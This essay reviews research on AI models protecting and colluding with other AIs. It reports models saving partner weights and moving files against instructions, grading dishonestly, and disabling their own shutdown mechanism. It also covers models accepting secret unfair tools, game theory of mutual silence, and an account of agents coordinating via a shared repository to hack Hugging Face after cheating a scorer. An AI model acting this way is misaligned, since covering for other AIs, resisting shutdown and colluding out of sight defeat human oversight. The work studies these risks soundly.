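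In the Berkeley team's follow-up, the model had to choose between saving its AI partner's weights and saving the files of a human partner with the same trust score, because the second server had free space for only one. In some runs, the model moved other company files to make room and saved both.

Confusion about instructions may also have played a part. In one published run, Gemini 3.1 Pro openly told the user in its final report that it had saved its partner's weights because of their high trust score. It called the file recording their past games a "foundational mandate", and seems to have read that history as an order to look after its partner. In another run, it wrote that it had moved the weights "to preserve continuity", which may have been ordinary caution with a valuable file. To test that explanation, the researchers replaced the weights with a customer database in some runs.

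There is a little evidence that the models were not just playing along with a simulation. In 16 runs of the follow-up, the model inspected the supposed weights and found a file that was almost entirely zeros. In two of these runs, it also found the script that faked the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behavior. But 16 runs are few, and a model that suspects a test might keep playing along.

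How a model treats other AIs could also depend on what its developer tells it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution that, according to Kahn, tells it to be "broadly safe" and not to help anyone "harm others", where "others" seems to mean humans. The constitution also says that Anthropic will try to keep the weights of models it no longer sells, and will look for ways to do so even if the company closes. Kahn notes that the constitution doesn't explicitly tell Claude to preserve copies of itself or other AIs, but that this promise might lead Claude to think that preventing deletion is important.

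That could help explain Claude's refusals, but other companies' models protected their partners too. The promise would also do little for the tutor, since a saved copy that nobody runs produces no quiz scores. The follow-up gave more specific instructions, either by adding a statement to company policy that the files, including model weights, were due for deletion and no longer needed, or by telling the model directly not to move them. The researchers nevertheless concluded that models resist the shutdown of other models in defiance of user instructions.

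### Protection without a stake

In these tests, the company never threatened to retrain the grading model if the second AI failed, so the failure would not have harmed the grader. In one version, the company threatened to retrain or replace graders that didn't follow the policy, so protecting the second AI risked harm to the grader without benefiting it. A model that weighed its own losses as the tutor did would have graded honestly every time.

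The spread in these tests was therefore 0, and the models protected their partners anyway. This shows that a tendency to protect other AIs can exist without linked fates, but it is not evidence that linked fates lead AIs to side with one another. A misaligned AI with the same tendency might cover for another AI even when distancing itself or reporting would serve its own goal better.

The models might still have seen a stake that the researchers didn't intend. By default, the model and its partner had the same name except for a number, as in "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". A model might infer that a policy that shuts down its partner will soon apply to it as well. The follow-up tested this by giving some models a partner from another company, or an invented one.

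Knowing of a partner also made some models more protective of themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro switched off its own shutdown mechanism 31 percent of the time when it knew of a partner and 1 percent when it didn't. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, the other model would "lose its partner." Fortune (2026) suggests that concern for the partner strengthened the models' motivation to defy their users, which resembles attachment more than a calculation about crackdowns.

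### The missing experiment

An experiment on linked fate would keep the task and the relationship between the AIs the same, and change only how exposing the other AI would affect the model. Suppose a model that runs a tutoring service finds a log showing that another company's AI has falsified records. The model then reads a policy document describing what will happen if people find out. The table gives three versions of the policy and what three kinds of model would do under each.

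| What the policy tells the model | A model that weighs its own losses | A model loyal to other AIs | A model that reports misconduct on principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will retrain it because of the other AI | Has no reason to report or to cover | Covers | Reports |
| Its maker will probably retrain it too, even if it reports | Stays silent | Covers | Reports |
| Its maker will probably retrain it too, unless it reports | Reports | Covers | Reports |

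Only the model that weighs its own losses changes its behavior when the policy changes. Using the earlier figures for the tutor, reporting would double its expected loss if it got no credit and cut that loss by two-thirds if it did, so the difference between the second and third rows should be easy to see. Researchers could also raise the chance of retraining in small steps to find the level at which a model stops ignoring the other AI.

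The model would need an assigned goal that retraining would remove, and ways to distance itself, such as asking for an audit. An assigned goal is a poor substitute for one learned in training, and the model may suspect that the policy is fictional. The experiment would therefore show only how models respond to a stake described to them, though it would still teach us more than an experiment with no stake.

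The Berkeley team's follow-up comes fairly close to testing this. It varies the partner's maker, the instructions and the harm to a human partner, but not what the partner's shutdown would do to the model itself. One of its grading tasks is almost a test of reporting. The partner has produced answers associated with the color red, which stand in for harmful content, and an honest grade would get it shut down. In another version, some models graded more honestly when they read that people were watching and would retrain or replace graders that broke the rules. This suggests that a stated consequence may influence what these models do, but the version changed the monitoring and the threat together, so it can't separate their effects.

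### Secret alliances between models

Models may also cooperate because they gain from it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret advantage over other AI players in two games. In one, a card game, four players bluff and challenge each other's bluffs. In the other, players collect apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. A model could accept either a private message channel or secret strategy hints, and would share the tool with a partner it chose. The offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and models could refuse it without penalty.

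Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. Four smaller models also played the games with the tools. The partners coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in the scores.

Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the unfair offer every time. When the researchers described the same tools without mentioning the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent. Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time. Claude's refusals of the unfair offer may not have been about fairness, since it also turned down tools that every player could use. More recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the tools when the description mentioned the unfairness and accepted them when it was neutral.

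When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight open-weight models accepted as often as before.

The game gives two players a common interest at the expense of the other two. Nobody punishes the partners if their secret comes out, so they have nothing like the tutor's expected loss from discovery. The victims are other AI players, which suggests that models don't treat AIs as a single side. Models also have no way to report the offer. The experiment shows that many models will join an alliance when they see a gain and no risk. It also shows that a small change in wording can reverse a refusal, so anyone who runs the missing experiment would have to try several wordings before drawing a conclusion.

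Models from different companies also had trouble forming alliances. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97 percent of the hints it accepted, and Claude always declined, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. If the misaligned tutor chose its partner this badly outside a test, the partner might report it to an auditor.

### When keeping quiet is stable

Suppose two AIs each know about the other's misconduct. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 points. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which collusion means both keep quiet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of model to study how much AIs need to know about each other to collude.

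Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code before choosing a move. A simple program might cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. Another cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Mathematicians have shown that two copies of this second program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Neither gains by switching to a program that won't cooperate, because its opponent would read the new code and stop cooperating.

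Real AIs seldom have full access to each other's workings, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones died out.

The invented example shows why. Suppose each AI can check whether the other follows the same rule, which is to keep quiet if the check identifies a fellow rule-follower and to report otherwise. If the check is right 90 percent of the time, an AI gets about 2.9 on average by following the rule and 1.4 by always reporting. If the check is right only half the time, it gets 2.25 on average by following the rule and 3 by always reporting. The two strategies do equally well when the check is right about 63 percent of the time.

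The tutor knows little about the freight AI, so the two would find it hard to trust each other to keep quiet. Two copies of one model know far more about each other. People could make collusion less stable by limiting what AIs can learn about one another, but this would also make it harder for the AIs to report one another's misconduct.

People can also give AIs more reason to report collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose copying the leniency programs that authorities use against price-fixing cartels. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Under such a program for AIs, the first AI to report collusion and hand over its logs would escape any penalty, and later ones would get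 smaller reductions. A platform could also run AIs whose only job is to find and report collusion.

Nobody has tested this proposal on the tutor's problem, and it faces familiar obstacles. Investigators may be unable to tell which AI caused a joint outcome. A developer can also release a slightly altered copy of a punished AI, and it isn't clear whether the penalty should follow the copy. MAN got immunity for its part in the cartel it reported, but the tutor had no part in what the freight AI did. It would need immunity for its own hidden goal, which few developers would grant.

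### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case of cooperation among AIs was unplanned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test, intending them to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through a shared software repository and turned it into a message board. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

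METR found that the vast majority of agents using the board at the height of the attack took part in it. Agents started and stopped at different times, so the other 500 did not necessarily refuse.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some passed work on to others and developed signals for claiming a task or calling a halt. Partly because they were all using one company's computers, these agents had much less trouble finding one another and sharing the work than the bystanders did in the invented example of six AIs.

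The attack is weak evidence about AIs with different goals, such as the tutor and the freight AI, which don't share the same kind of task. Most of the agents were copies of one model, although the test also used others, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had the same kind of task and believed the same automated scorer would judge them. A trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would work for the rest, so they had a common interest even without the threat of a crackdown. Helping one another had little downside, since there is no sign that one agent's success reduced another's.

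Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this seems irrational for each agent individually. But METR reports that agents sometimes took such risks when they believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer in a way the scorer would reject. These agents had little left to lose. Others may have acted from something closer to generosity, or from a habit of teamwork learned in training, and the transcripts aren't enough to fully distinguish these motives.

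At least one agent judged another agent's activity to be malicious and decided not to take part, according to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A commenter asked for its name so that people could honor "virtuous agents" like it. An AI that learned of such recognition from its training data might conclude that people notice when an AI refuses to join in misbehavior. But being noticed would benefit the tutor only if it also kept people from retraining the tutor.
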